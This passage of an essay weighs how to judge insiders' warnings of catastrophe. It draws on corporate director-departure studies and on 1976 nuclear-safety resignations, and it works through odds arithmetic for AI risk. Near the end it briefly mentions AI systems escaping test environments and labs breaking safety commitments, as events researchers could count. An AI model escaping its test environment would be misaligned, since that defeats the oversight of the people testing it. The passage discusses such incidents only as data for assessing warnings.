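Nobody can work out a success rate from famous cases such as Parnas, the mirror-life scientists and Duesberg. The director studies avoid this problem by counting every departure, including the thousands that have been forgotten. They can do so because bad events are common in business. Even then, the effect is so small that a researcher would need about 2,600 surprise departures, and as many comparison cases, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase from 18.8 to 21.9 percent.

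There are far fewer outcomes to count for warnings of catastrophe. In February 1976 Robert Pollard, a safety official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, resigned and said publicly that the Indian Point reactors near New York City were unsafe. That month three engineers also resigned from General Electric over the dangers of nuclear power. One of them, Dale Bridenbaugh, had been studying weaknesses in the Mark I reactor containment design. Indian Point had no major accident before its last reactor closed in 2021. In 2011 reactors with Mark I containments at Fukushima in Japan melted down and released radiation after a tsunami cut off their power.

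Later events don't establish that Pollard was wrong or that Bridenbaugh was right. A plant with a 20 percent chance of a disaster during its lifetime will usually avoid one, and the tsunami was not the kind of failure that Bridenbaugh had been studying.

Suppose that refusers give each new AI system a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and skeptics give it 1 percent. Each system that causes no catastrophe shifts the odds toward the skeptics' view by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Shifting the odds by a factor of 20 would take 32 such systems, each an independent test. By the refusers' estimate, the world would by then have taken a 97 percent risk of at least one catastrophe.

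When people act on a warning, they may prevent the accident that would have shown it was right. Suppose insiders warn about 20 projects, 10 of which are dangerous. Their employers fix 8 of those 10 in response, and the other 2 have accidents. Someone who counted accidents would conclude that only 2 of the 20 warnings were right, when 10 were. It is just as easy to credit a false alarm, since anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster. To tell a warning that prevented an accident from a false alarm, outsiders need to know what changed after the warning and whether inspectors found the fault that the insider had described.

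For AI, researchers could use the directors' study's method to test whether unexpected departures from safety teams tend to come before security breaches, escapes from test environments or broken safety commitments, which happen more often than catastrophes. The directors' study covered 2,282 companies, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs, so a clear answer could take many years. The labs also report many of these incidents themselves, so those that report honestly might appear more dangerous than those that don't.

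A good record on such events would show that departing researchers notice trouble early, but it would be much weaker evidence for their forecasts of extinction. A refuser who wants to help outsiders judge those forecasts can add short-term predictions, such as what the next model will be able to do and which safeguard will fail first.
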